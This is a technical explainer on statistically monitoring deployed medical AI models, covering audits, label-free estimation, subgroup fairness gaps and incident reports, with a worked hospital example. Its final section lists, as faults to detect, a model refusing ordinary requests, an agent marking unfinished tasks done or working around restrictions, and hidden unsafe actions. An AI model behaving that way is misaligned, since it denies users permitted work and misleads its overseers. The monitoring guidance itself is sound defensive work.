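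Marsigli and Lopez de Haro instead improve how cases are selected within each layer. They set each case's chance of selection using a rough guide to its likely error, such as the model's uncertainty, then weight the case by the inverse of that chance, so a case twice as likely to be selected counts half as much. They simulated audits on six datasets. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way did as well as about 900 chosen at random. On credit defaults, 500 labels did as well as about 700 chosen at random. Choosing by uncertainty without layers did slightly worse than random selection on a breast cancer dataset, but better than the combined method on another set of digits.

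All these designs rely on the model being uncertain where it is wrong, but some faults cause errors where the model is confident. After the scanner change, for example, the clinic's missed patients have ordinary low scores. A random audit of 500 scans finds one of the roughly 13 extra misses about every three weeks. The stratified audit includes fewer low-score scans, so it takes nearly five weeks to find one. Either audit covers only about ten of the clinic's unflagged scans a week, so a group as small as this clinic's patients needs its own sample.

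Teams often also have labels for cases they chose to improve the model rather than to measure it. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that these labels concentrate on difficult cases and so make the model look worse than it is. It recommends setting aside an independent, representative sample and including its cost in the labelling budget. The team should also record how it selected each case, because without that record it can't later work out the weights needed to correct for the selection.

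### Estimating errors from the model's own confidence

If a model's scores are calibrated, they can be used to estimate how often it is wrong. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without new labels. For example, a scan with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the expected number of diseased scans.

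The 2,000 flagged scans have an average score of 0.72, so the expected number of true flags is 2,000 × 0.72 = 1,440, leaving 560 expected false flags. The 18,000 unflagged scans average 0.0089, so the expected number of misses is about 160. Estimated sensitivity is therefore 1,440 / (1,440 + 160) = 90%, and the team can calculate it as soon as the model has run. Kivimäki and colleagues also derive the probability distribution of each count, which gives a confidence interval. They prove that the estimated rates are right on average if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

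However, many faults damage calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose the clinic's flagged and unflagged scans have the same average scores after the scanner change as before. The method then estimates about 20 true positives among the 27 flagged scans and about three misses among the 373 unflagged ones. This gives an estimated sensitivity of 86%, when the real figure is 50%. In effect, the method estimates that fewer of the clinic's patients were ill that week.

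A change in the disease's prevalence has a similar effect. If disease falls from 8% to 6% of scans and nothing else changes, scans that the model still scores at 0.30 should now have a 24% chance of showing disease. The wider definition of disease doesn't change the scores, so the estimate would not show any of the fall in sensitivity.

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested methods for estimating a model's accuracy without labels on three public collections containing nearly 500,000 chest X-rays. They trained models on each collection and tested them on all three. On average, the estimates were within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy on images from the model's own collection, but were off by about five points on the others. An error of five points would make the estimate useless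 for the X-ray model, whose accuracy is only 4.4 points above that of a model that never flags anything.

Adding up raw scores gave particularly poor estimates of precision, which the team attributes to poor calibration. A corrected version did better. It uses old labelled scans to find a cut-off such that the share of flagged scans scoring above it equals the known precision, and does the same for unflagged scans. It then applies both cut-offs to new data. But when the researchers changed the share of diseased patients from the original 38% to values between 5% and 95%, every method had serious errors on some measures.

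Newer methods reduce the error without removing its cause. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks, but they still calibrate on labelled data collected before the shift. The method in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* adapts to changes in the inputs and was tested on more than 900 combinations of model and US census data. But as Leest and colleagues note, methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, which is often what a hospital wants to check.

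A label-free estimate is therefore most useful as a quick figure to compare with the audit. The scores of the 500 audited scans add up to about 4.4 expected misses. If radiologists find 16, as they would under the wider definition, a given score no longer corresponds to the same probability as before.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

The audit can also help correct for errors in automatic labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few reliable labels with many automatic predictions to get confidence intervals that are valid regardless of the quality of the predictions.

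Suppose a second AI model, the checker, reads all the unflagged scans. Call its verdict on a scan f, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and the radiologist's verdict y. The checker's average over many scans is precise but probably biased. The audit measures that bias, because there the hospital has both verdicts on the same scans and can average y − f. Adding the two gives the prediction-powered estimate of the miss rate:

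estimate = (average of f over the unaudited scans) + (average of y − f over the audited scans)

If the audited scans are a random sample, f has the same expected value in both parts of the estimate, so it cancels out and leaves the expected value of y. The estimate is therefore right on average, even if the checker is poor.

Suppose that in one week the checker marks 175 of the 17,500 unaudited scans as diseased (1.0%) and 7 of the 500 audited ones (1.4%), while radiologists find disease in 6 of those 500 (1.2%). The estimate is 1.0% + (1.2% − 1.4%) = 0.8%, or 144 misses among 18,000 scans. The audit alone would have given an estimate of 216, and the true number is 160. The checker's higher rate in the audit was a sign that the sample happened to contain more disease than usual, and the formula adjusted for this.

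A bad checker adds noise, however. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the automatic labels:

estimate = λ × (average of f over the unaudited scans) + (average of y − λf over the audited scans)

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary audit estimate, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f, reduced slightly because the number of unaudited scans is limited.

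Suppose the checker finds 120 of the 160 misses and wrongly marks 60 healthy scans. The audit alone has a standard error of 76 misses. Adding the checker at full weight (λ = 1) lowers this to about 61. The best weight, roughly two thirds, lowers it to 54, the same as for an audit of about 970 scans alone. In the week above, a weight of two thirds gives an estimate of 168 misses. If the checker instead wrongly marked 180 healthy scans, full weight would raise the standard error from 76 to about 90, while a weight of 0.4 would lower it to 64.

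The team has to estimate the best weight from data, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for one version of the method, derived for normally distributed data. With n human labels, the automatic labels are worth using only if their correlation with the true ones is at least 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.06 for 500 labels and 0.21 for 50. The checker's correlation of about 0.7 is well above both, but each audit includes only four or five misses, so a hospital would be wise to set the weight from several months of past audits.

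The practical gain so far is modest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built an alarm on this estimate in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In an image test, it went off about 160 steps after the error rate became unacceptable, compared with 200 for an alarm that used only human labels. A label-free alarm never went off during the test.

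### When the model changes the outcome it predicts

A model that predicts future illness is harder to monitor than one that reads scans, because doctors act on its predictions, and treatment can change whether a patient becomes ill but not what a scan showed. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return to hospital within 30 days without extra care. If doctors follow up all 100 and prevent half of the returns, only 20 come back. Precision then appears to be 20% instead of 40%, because each prevented readmission looks like a false alarm, and it would appear lower still if doctors prevented more of them.

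Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve this. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) notes that untreated patients are disproportionately those with a low predicted risk, so they no longer represent all patients. Other effects can make the model look more accurate than it is. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model had earlier rated high-risk, which makes the prediction come true.

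Feng and colleagues compared ways to monitor such a model in a simulated case study. Their model predicts readmission within 30 days, and a clinician then either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or discharges the patient without one. The model gives a risk for each option. They considered three things a hospital could check:

- whether the average predictive values (the shares of positive and negative predictions that prove correct) stay above set limits
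- whether they stay above set limits in each named subgroup
- whether the predicted risks are overconfident, meaning more extreme than the real risks, in any subgroup

For each of these, the data could come from ordinary practice or from randomising who gets an appointment. The two checks on predictive values correct for treatment by weighting. A patient who had a 20% chance of being sent home without an appointment, and was sent home, counts five times, once for themselves and four times for similar patients who got appointments. This works only if every patient had some chance of either option, and a trusted model makes this less likely because doctors nearly always follow it. Without randomisation, the hospital must also run a preliminary study to learn who gets appointments, and assume it has recorded every factor that influences both the appointment and the outcome.

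The check for overconfidence needs no weights. It compares each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted for the option the patient received. In ordinary practice, it still assumes that no unrecorded factor affects the comparison, but it requires no preliminary study. Its alerts are harder to interpret because they don't correspond to a familiar measure such as precision.

The researchers simulated a sudden rise in readmission risk after 500 patients. They ran 12 versions, varying the size of the rise, which patients it affected, and whether it affected those with or without an appointment. They included a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. This monitor was the fastest to detect the change when it affected the whole population, partly because precision had already dropped as soon as doctors began using the model. In other versions it was among the slowest.

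Among the monitors that allowed for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when the change was small or confined to a few patients. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the risk had risen for patients with appointments. It slowed detection when the risk had risen for patients without appointments, because it left fewer patients in that group. Randomisation made little difference to the overconfidence check. Feng and colleagues conclude that running this check on ordinary, non-randomised data is a reasonable choice for their case.

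That conclusion depends on the model being well calibrated when monitoring begins. The check is so sensitive that it can raise an alert over a small subgroup for which the model was never accurate, so the hospital may need to recalibrate the model first. All 12 versions contained a real fault, so testing the monitors on them shows how well each detects a fault but little about how often each would raise a false alarm in practice.

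### Where to spend a limited labelling budget

One way to save labels is to collect more of them only when the inputs look unusual. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, tested when this helps, using models trained on Californian census data to predict people's incomes and travel times. Input shifts alone were a poor guide to whether a model would make more errors. The income data from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore used unusual inputs to trigger more labelling, but raised alarms only on the basis of the labels.

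When only 0.2% to 1% of cases could be labeled, this approach caught harmful input shifts sooner than policies that used only past labels to decide when to request new ones. The best of three such policies took between 3.4 and 19.5 times as long, and the gap grew as the labeling limit fell. This is partly because a monitor that labels every hundredth case may have to let 99 pass after a fault before it gets another label. Cao proves that no policy based only on past labels can avoid this delay in the worst case.

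The input trigger failed when errors rose without any change in the inputs. On the travel-time task with the smallest budget, it missed the fault in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases each. A policy using only past labels missed it in 2 runs, and a hybrid that split the budget between the two approaches missed it in 49. The hybrid was almost as fast as the input trigger when the inputs did shift, so it looks like the best of the three for a team that doesn't know what kind of fault to expect. The drawback is that the budget applied only to normal conditions, so after the harmless shift in DC, the input trigger requested labels for more than 99% of cases.

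When several automatic labellers are available at different prices, the team must also choose among them. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works within a single budget. It sends each case to a suitable set of automatic labellers, then selects cases for human labelling in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. It weights the results to keep the overall estimate unbiased.

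For the X-ray hospital, Cao's results support continuing the random audit of 500 every week, whatever the inputs look like. The hospital could also reserve some extra reading time for sites where the flag rate or scores have moved. After the clinic's fall from 40 flags to 27, the hospital would immediately send radiologists 100 unflagged scans from there, instead of the ten or so that the ordinary audit covers. The reserve needs a firm weekly limit, because otherwise a harmless change across the whole network could leave radiologists with all 18,000 scans to read.

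## Comparing results between groups

The hospital could read 100 extra scans from the clinic to find out how much disease the model misses there. To judge whether the clinic's patients are worse off than others, the team also has to decide which type of error to compare, based on how each type affects patients.

In the X-ray network, a miss means that someone with disease goes home untreated, while a false flag takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time. The team should therefore compare sensitivity first. The fault at the clinic looks much smaller on other measures.

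| | Rest of the network | Clinic after the scanner change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | 72% | 59% |
| Flag rate | 10% | 7% |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 3% |

If a flag led straight to a biopsy, false flags would injure healthy patients. The false-positive rate would then matter far more, because it is a healthy patient's risk of a needless biopsy. Doctors can use precision to judge how much to trust a flag. In a group with low precision, they would perform many biopsies for each case of disease they found.

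The flag rate matters when a flag brings a benefit that is in short supply. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refers patients to extra care after they leave hospital. A group with a low flag rate gets less of that care. This harms the group only if it needs the care as much as others do, so the paper also compares the share of patients who needed a referral and didn't get one.

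*KAISEN* uses the same approach to choose a measure for three hospital models. It prioritizes the rate of missed cases for a model that predicts readmission, because a false alarm wastes some nursing time, while a missed patient goes home sick and without support. For sepsis warnings, it also chooses missed cases, citing research in which each hour's delay in treating septic shock was associated with an average drop in survival of about 7.6%. But it compares groups at a fixed alarm rate, since a model can always miss fewer cases by raising more alarms. For a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital, *KAISEN* chooses calibration. Doctors use the estimate when they talk to families about continuing treatment, so overestimating the risk for one group can do harm even if the model ranks patients correctly.

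These comparisons can be no more reliable than the labels they use. *KAISEN* cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a widely used American model gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. Its designers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. A monitor that also used cost as its label could have shown the model working well for both groups.

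### Why groups can't match on every measure

The equalized-odds difference combines sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), with the false-positive rate (FPR). For groups a and b it is the larger of two gaps:

equalized-odds difference = max(|TPRₐ − TPR_b|, |FPRₐ − FPR_b|)

After the scanner change, the clinic and the rest of the network differ by 40 percentage points, all from sensitivity. The team should always look at the gaps in both sensitivity and false-positive rate, because the single figure treats them as equally bad. At the clinic, a five-point drop in sensitivity means one or two more missed patients a week, while a five-point rise in the false-positive rate means about 18 more false flags.

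A model with no equalized-odds difference can still look very unequal on precision. Let p be the share of a group with disease, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Then:

precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose disease is four times as common in one group as in another, and the X-ray model has its usual sensitivity and false-positive rate in both.

| Per 1,000 scans | Group with 4% disease | Group with 16% disease |
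|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans | 40 | 160 |
| True flags (90% sensitivity) | 36 | 144 |
| False flags (3% false-positive rate) | 29 | 26 |
| Precision | 55% | 85% |
| False flags allowed if precision must be 72% | 14 | 56 |
| False-positive rate that results | 1.5% | 6.7% |

In the last two rows, the hospital requires equal precision and keeps sensitivity at 90%, which makes a healthy patient in the second group more than four times as likely to get a false flag as one in the first. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same disease rate or the model makes no false flags. Calibration conflicts with equal error rates in a similar way. When *KAISEN* recalibrated a model separately for each group in synthetic data, calibration improved, but the equalized-odds difference fell in only 19 of 48 runs.

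Some gaps are therefore a result of arithmetic, and the team needs to know which ones to expect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected gaps depend on how the data arise. An X-ray model predicts a disease from the marks the disease causes. If the disease causes the same marks in both groups, a model that doesn't use group membership has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both, however common the disease is in each. A readmission model predicts a later outcome from its causes, such as age and past illness. If the same history carries the same risk in both groups, a well-fitted model is calibrated in both, but its sensitivity and false-positive rate will usually differ. So a gap in sensitivity is a better warning sign for the X-ray model, and a gap in calibration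 is a better one for the readmission model.

Even a gap in sensitivity can come from the mix of cases. Suppose the X-ray model detects 95% of advanced disease and 70% of early disease in every group. If 80% of the disease in one group is advanced, the model's sensitivity for that group is 90%. If only half is advanced in another group, its sensitivity there is 82.5%. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting the cases so that both groups have the same mix, which would remove the gap in this example. Patients in the second group would still go home with undetected disease more often, and Herlihy and colleagues stress that explaining a gap doesn't lessen the harm. But the hospital would know that it needs to improve the detection of early disease in both groups.

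Weighting can't correct a comparison if the labelled cases misrepresent a group. If one clinic follows up only its sickest patients, the system's results there may differ from those at another clinic because of which patients are in the data. Pfohl and colleagues warn that no test on the data alone can show whether this explains the difference without assumptions about how patients came to be included.

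For routine alerts, it makes sense to compare each group's gap with that group's own baseline. The low-disease group's usual precision of 55% would then not raise an alert, but a fall to 45% would. The team still has to review the baseline gaps at least once, because a model may have been failing a group since deployment.

### Choosing the groups

Most teams will start with traits the law protects, such as race, sex, age and disability. A model can work poorly for one of these groups even if the trait isn't an input. *KAISEN* describes a study in which pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen from a fingertip, missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The error will carry over to any model that uses those readings.

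Sites and devices are also worth comparing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both, along with demographics, among the differences that can widen gaps in diagnosis. These comparisons also give investigators a place to start, such as a scanner's settings or service history.

Comparing patients by combinations of traits can reveal differences that comparing them by one trait misses. In research on chest X-rays that *KAISEN* cites, models missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even though the models ranked patients well overall. But groups shrink quickly as traits are combined. Herlihy and colleagues' sample of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half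 of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients. In the X-ray network, two sexes, four age bands, ten sites and three scanner types would make 240 combinations, each averaging 83 scans and eight flags a week.

Analysts often drop small groups or merge them into "other". Herlihy and colleagues object that merging can combine very different patients and hide a harm that affects only some of them. A monitor could instead track each trait separately, along with a short list of combinations that someone has a reason to worry about.

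It also helps to know whether a combination of traits has a problem beyond those of the separate traits. If the AI system does badly on women and on people over 80, those two problems alone may explain poor results for women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues test this by checking whether a statistical model with terms for combinations of traits fits the results better than one with terms for only the separate traits.

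### When nobody recorded the group

Monitoring still requires a record of traits such as ethnicity, even when they have been removed from the model's inputs. The most reliable way to get this information is to ask patients, explain why and let them decline. Patients with no recorded answer should form a separate group, because they may differ from the rest. At a busy emergency department, for example, staff might skip the question for the sickest people.

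Where asking is impossible, a team can guess membership from something it does know, such as a postcode. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and make a real gap look smaller. If the guesses are wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's errors, and disease is equally common in both groups, then for sensitivity:

measured gap = true gap × (share of members among people guessed to be members − share of members among everyone else)

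Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients, and a guess about who belongs to it identifies 80% of members but also wrongly includes 5% of other patients. Only 64% of the patients it picks out are members, and about 2% of the remaining patients are members too. A true 20-point gap in sensitivity between members and other patients then appears as about 12 points. If the group makes up only 2% of patients, about a quarter of those picked out are members, and the gap appears as about five points.

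The guesses could also exaggerate a gap. If a postcode mainly identifies group members who live near a clinic with an old scanner, the group's results will partly reflect the scanner's quality. The hospital can check the guesses by asking a few hundred randomly chosen patients which group they belong to. Their answers will also provide the shares for the formula.

### Too few cases to tell

The clinic's patients are easy to identify, but there are few of them. About 40 of their scans get a flag each week, and normally 72% of the flags are right. The standard error of the clinic's weekly precision is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 40), or 7.1 percentage points. A 10-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so an alert set at 10 points in either direction goes off by chance in about 16% of weeks. After the scanner change it goes off in roughly 60% of weeks, so the team can learn little from either an alert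 or a quiet week.

Misses are even rarer. The ordinary audit covers about ten of the clinic's 360 unflagged scans a week and finds a miss about once every 11 weeks. Each audited scan represents 36 unflagged scans, so the clinic's estimated sensitivity is 100% in most weeks and drops to 44% in a week when the audit finds one miss.

If radiologists audited 100 scans a week, they would find a miss about every eight days, and each miss they found would count as only 3.6 misses in the estimate. Estimated sensitivity would be 89% if they found one miss, 80% if they found two and 73% if they found three.

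| | Ten scans a week, alert at one miss | 100 scans a week, alert at three misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks with a false alarm | 9% | 6% |
| Chance of catching the scanner fault in its first week | 35% | 81% |

Before setting any alert, the team can calculate the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. The calculation also depends on the chosen false-alarm rate, usually 5%. When the comparison group is much larger, as the rest of the network is here, this difference is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the 80%). For the clinic's precision in a single week, that is 20 percentage points.

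| Weeks of data | Flagged scans | Standard error | Chance of a 10-point gap with no fault | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.1 points | 16% | 20 points |
| 4 | 160 | 3.5 points | 0.5% | 10 points |
| 16 | 640 | 1.8 points | almost none | 5 points |

For sensitivity, the minimum detectable difference depends on the number of diseased patients. Even if radiologists read all 400 of the clinic's scans, they would find only about 32 with disease, and the minimum detectable difference would be about 15 points. In *KAISEN*, dividing patients by race left about nine positive cases in the smallest group, and the minimum detectable difference was 60 points. The study found no significant gap between age groups in any of its 16 simulated diseases, but the average gap was 11 points and the minimum detectable difference was 33, so the result doesn't show that the model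 performed equally well across age groups.

*KAISEN* recommends reporting the minimum next to every gap, but only as a guide. Twelve of the 15 traits in the study had average gaps below their minimum, yet the gaps for seven of those 12 were significant in all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the formula for the minimum treats both groups as if they were the size of the smallest group.

### What more certainty costs

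The simplest remedy is a longer window, but it has the same drawback as pooling several weeks of audits. After the first bad week, three-quarters of the data in a four-week window still comes from before the scanner change. Waiting for four full weeks of bad data would mean about 51 extra missed patients.

Oversampling, or auditing more of a small group than its share, is faster. If the hospital keeps its total at 500 scans and moves 90 of them to the clinic, the standard error of the network's estimated misses rises from 76 to about 83. That loss of precision is small for one clinic, but fifty groups of this size would need 5,000 audited scans a week, ten times the present number.

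The extra scans must still be chosen at random within the clinic. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested the effect of non-random sampling on 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The error in average satisfaction persisted as the samples grew, while the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong answer. A clinic that sends in the scans its doctors find suspicious would create the same problem.

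Another remedy, shrinkage, uses no extra labels. It pulls a noisy group's result toward the average of all groups:

adjusted result = γ × group's own result + (1 − γ) × average, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true results between groups, and d is the variance of this group's result due to chance. A large group has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and shrinkage hardly changes its result. The same problem arises in medical trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that people tend to read too much into the most extreme groups, and cites evidence from repeated trials that shrunken estimates can predict better.

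The gains can be large for small groups. In their diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found that three methods of this kind were much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method gave confidence intervals that were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But Kawano and colleagues found that pulling results toward a common average barely helped by itself. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 labels for each, and the typical error of the separate estimates was 8.2 percentage points. It fell to 5.9 only when they added a good predictor of which questions were hard and shared information between related tasks. In the chatbot data, similar additions cut the average interval width from 15 points to seven on a 100-point scale for the quarter of groups with the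 least data. Users in those groups were also the least satisfied, which made precise estimates most useful there.

Shrinkage can seriously weaken an alarm by hiding a real fault in one group. Suppose true precision varies between groups with a standard deviation of four points. In the week after the scanner change, the clinic has 27 flags and a precision of 59%, with a standard error of 8.6 points. Then γ is 16 / (16 + 74), or 0.18, and the adjusted precision is 70%, almost the same as in the other groups. The formula attributes most of the clinic's drop to chance, which is correct for most groups in most weeks but not for a group with a fault. Shrunken figures are therefore better suited to a quarterly report than to an alert. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, gives shrinkage a similar secondary role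 and sets in advance how large a gap would matter clinically.

The team can also replace a fixed limit with a test that adapts to group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian method for smaller groups. The Bayesian method starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts and gives a range of plausible gaps. The paper reports unfair treatment only if this range excludes zero.

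They compared this test with a fixed limit of 10 points on two public datasets, one about reoffending and one about income, which they split at random 20 times. For one small group, the fixed limit signalled a violation in about half of the splits, whereas the test signalled none in any of them. For a large group, the test detected a small gap that the fixed limit missed. Like the drift tests, this test therefore still needs a tolerance for gaps too small to matter.

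Some groups are too small for any test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 90% of people a negative result, a group needs at least 35 members before it can show a significant shortage of positive results, even if it has none. The X-ray model leaves 90% of scans unflagged, so the same minimum applies to it. The clinic is large enough, but its 16 true flags out of 27 are compatible with a true precision from about 41% to 76%. That range includes the normal 72%, so the test would not find a significant difference.

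Shrinkage and adaptive tests take no reading time, but they don't provide new information about the clinic. For a group this small, auditing more scans seems the most worthwhile option, at least when the hospital has some reason for concern.

### Looking for groups nobody listed

All this works only if someone thought to list the clinic as a group. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that random checks rarely detect harms to small or poorly described groups. A fault may also affect a combination that no one would guess, such as thin patients scanned on one machine's night setting.

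Dolin and colleagues propose starting with a test that needs no list of groups. For every labelled case, the team records the features of the patient and scan, and whether the model was right. It then tests whether the joint distribution of features and correctness has changed since the baseline. One suitable method, the Friedman-Rafsky test, connects all the old and new cases in a tree with the shortest possible total length, so that links tend to join similar cases. If nothing has changed, many links join an old case to a new one. There are fewer of these links if errors have moved to a new part of the data, because the recent errors cluster together.

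The test can detect a change even if average accuracy is steady, for example if the model has improved on one scanner and got worse on another. It can also detect a change when the model is working as well as before. For example, having more elderly patients in winter changes the joint distribution, which includes the features. The team should therefore check separately whether the mix of patients has changed. Dolin and colleagues add that tests can lose power as the number of features grows.

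An alert from this test doesn't show which group is affected, so the next step is to search all groups above a minimum size for the one where the system's performance has fallen most. Dolin and colleagues describe this as an open problem. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of features, and the hospital can't label enough cases to measure them all. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* proposes Bayesian optimisation, which uses results from the groups labelled so far to predict which other group is likely to be worst. The hospital then labels some of that group's cases and repeats the process. The paper reports finding the worst group with few labels on several real datasets.

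The worst group in a long search will look bad by chance, whatever the search method. Suppose the hospital searches 200 groups with 40 flagged scans each, and the model's true precision is 72% in every group. The lowest observed precision will be around 52%. In a standard test of that group alone, using the same data, the 20-point drop would be statistically significant.

The team therefore has to confirm the finding on cases that played no part in the search. It can set aside half of the labelled data at the start, or write down the group's definition and audit new cases that fit it. If the 20-point drop was luck, the group's precision will return to about 72% on average. If the drop is real, it will persist, though probably in a milder form, because the search favours groups whose bad luck has added to a real problem. (Dividing the false-alarm limit among all the groups also helps, at the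 price of missing more real faults.)

### Learning from incident reports

Patients and staff may notice a problem before an audit reveals it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find harmed groups using only reports and each group's share of everyone who uses the system. As reports arrive, the team tests whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of users, where β is a number the team chooses, such as 1.5 or 2.

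Some groups complain more readily than others, so a high share of reports doesn't prove a high rate of harm. The method therefore assumes that a group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its rate of harm is then at least β/b times the average. For example, if b is 1.25 and β is 1.75, the group's members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. Nobody can work out b from the reports alone, so the team has to justify it with other evidence. The basic version also assumes that reports are independent of one another, which fails if one news story prompts a hundred of them.

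Dai and colleagues compare several tests and favour one that works like a series of bets. Each group's score starts at zero, rises with each report from that group and falls slightly with each report from anyone else. The team investigates a group when its score passes a fixed limit. The test is anytime-valid, meaning the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group stays below a set level however often the team checks the scores.

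They tried it on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups by age and sex and β set at 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that both groups have a raised risk. However, the researchers knew to look for myocarditis, which people had only begun to suspect in early 2021.

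The reports also lacked race, so the researchers couldn't test for differences by race, and the vaccination figures gave age and sex only separately. The researchers estimated the share of each combination by multiplying the age share by the sex share, which can mislead. If 40% of a hospital's patients are over 65 and half are women, multiplying suggests that 20% are women over 65. If the true share is 24%, because women live longer, that group will seem over-represented by a fifth when nothing is wrong.

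A second trial used 2019 mortgage data with simulated complaints from rejected applicants. Harm meant being rejected despite healthy finances. With 115 groups and β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports when people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, and the first group it flagged had 1.7 times the average rate of harm. Raising β to 1.8 increased the average to more than 16,000 reports. A quicker test, whose guarantee is only approximate, did worse in one setting where people with poor finances complained most, as the groups it flagged first had, on average, only 1.05 times the usual rate of harm.

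This would be slow for the X-ray network. After the scanner change, the clinic has 2% of the patients but about 9% of the misses. If one in ten missed patients files a report, the network would receive about 17 reports a week. With fifty groups, β set to 2 and a 10% limit on the chance of ever flagging a group wrongly, the betting test would need about 250 reports, or 14 weeks, to flag the clinic. The audit of 100 clinic scans would usually find the fault in its first week. Reports are more useful for harms that a radiologist can't see on a scan, such as long delays or repeated needless recalls at one site.

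## Choosing statistics for language models and agents

The X-ray model gives each scan a score, and teams later learn whether the patient has the disease. A language model writes text, so teams have no single score to chart, and a reply can be partly right, or correct but useless. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or filling in a form, and it can reach the right result through poorly chosen actions. Teams therefore rely on indirect signs of quality, most of which depend on how people use the system as well as how well it works.

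Suppose the hospital network also uses a language model to write each patient a letter explaining the result. The model writes 20,000 letters a week, 2,500 of them in Spanish, and clerks glance over the letters before posting them. An agent books follow-up appointments for the 1,440 patients a week whose disease the radiologists confirm.

### What to count

The team can take most of the usual statistics straight from the log, but a rise in any of them could mean more than one thing.

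| Statistic | Fault that could cause a rise | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (requests the model declines) | An update makes the model decline ordinary requests | More people ask for things it should decline |
| User corrections (edits, complaints, thumbs-down) | The text has got worse | Clerks are checking more carefully |
| Retries (the same request again) | The first answer was unusable or never arrived | Users like to compare several versions |
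| Task completion | The agent marks unfinished tasks as done, or works around a restriction | The system has improved, or the tasks are easier |
| Tool errors (failed calls to outside programs) | The agent sends invalid inputs | The booking software is down |
| Policy flags (outputs that a filter marks as breaking a rule) | The model breaks more rules | Someone has changed the filter |

A fall in corrections can also be a bad sign. If the clerks are busy and stop reading the letters, they will make fewer corrections, however bad the letters are.

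The hospital should verify task completion without relying on the agent's last message. It should count a booking as complete only if the appointment is in the clinic's calendar. Naveed and colleagues point out that a good final result can still hide loops, needless tool calls or an unsafe action, so the team has to follow the chain of actions as well as the outcome.

Tool errors can also give an earlier warning than the completion rate. Suppose a booking takes ten tool calls, and the share of calls that fail rises from 1% to 5%. If failures are independent, the share of bookings with at least one failed call rises from about 10% to 40%. The completion rate might hardly change, because the agent retries failed calls.

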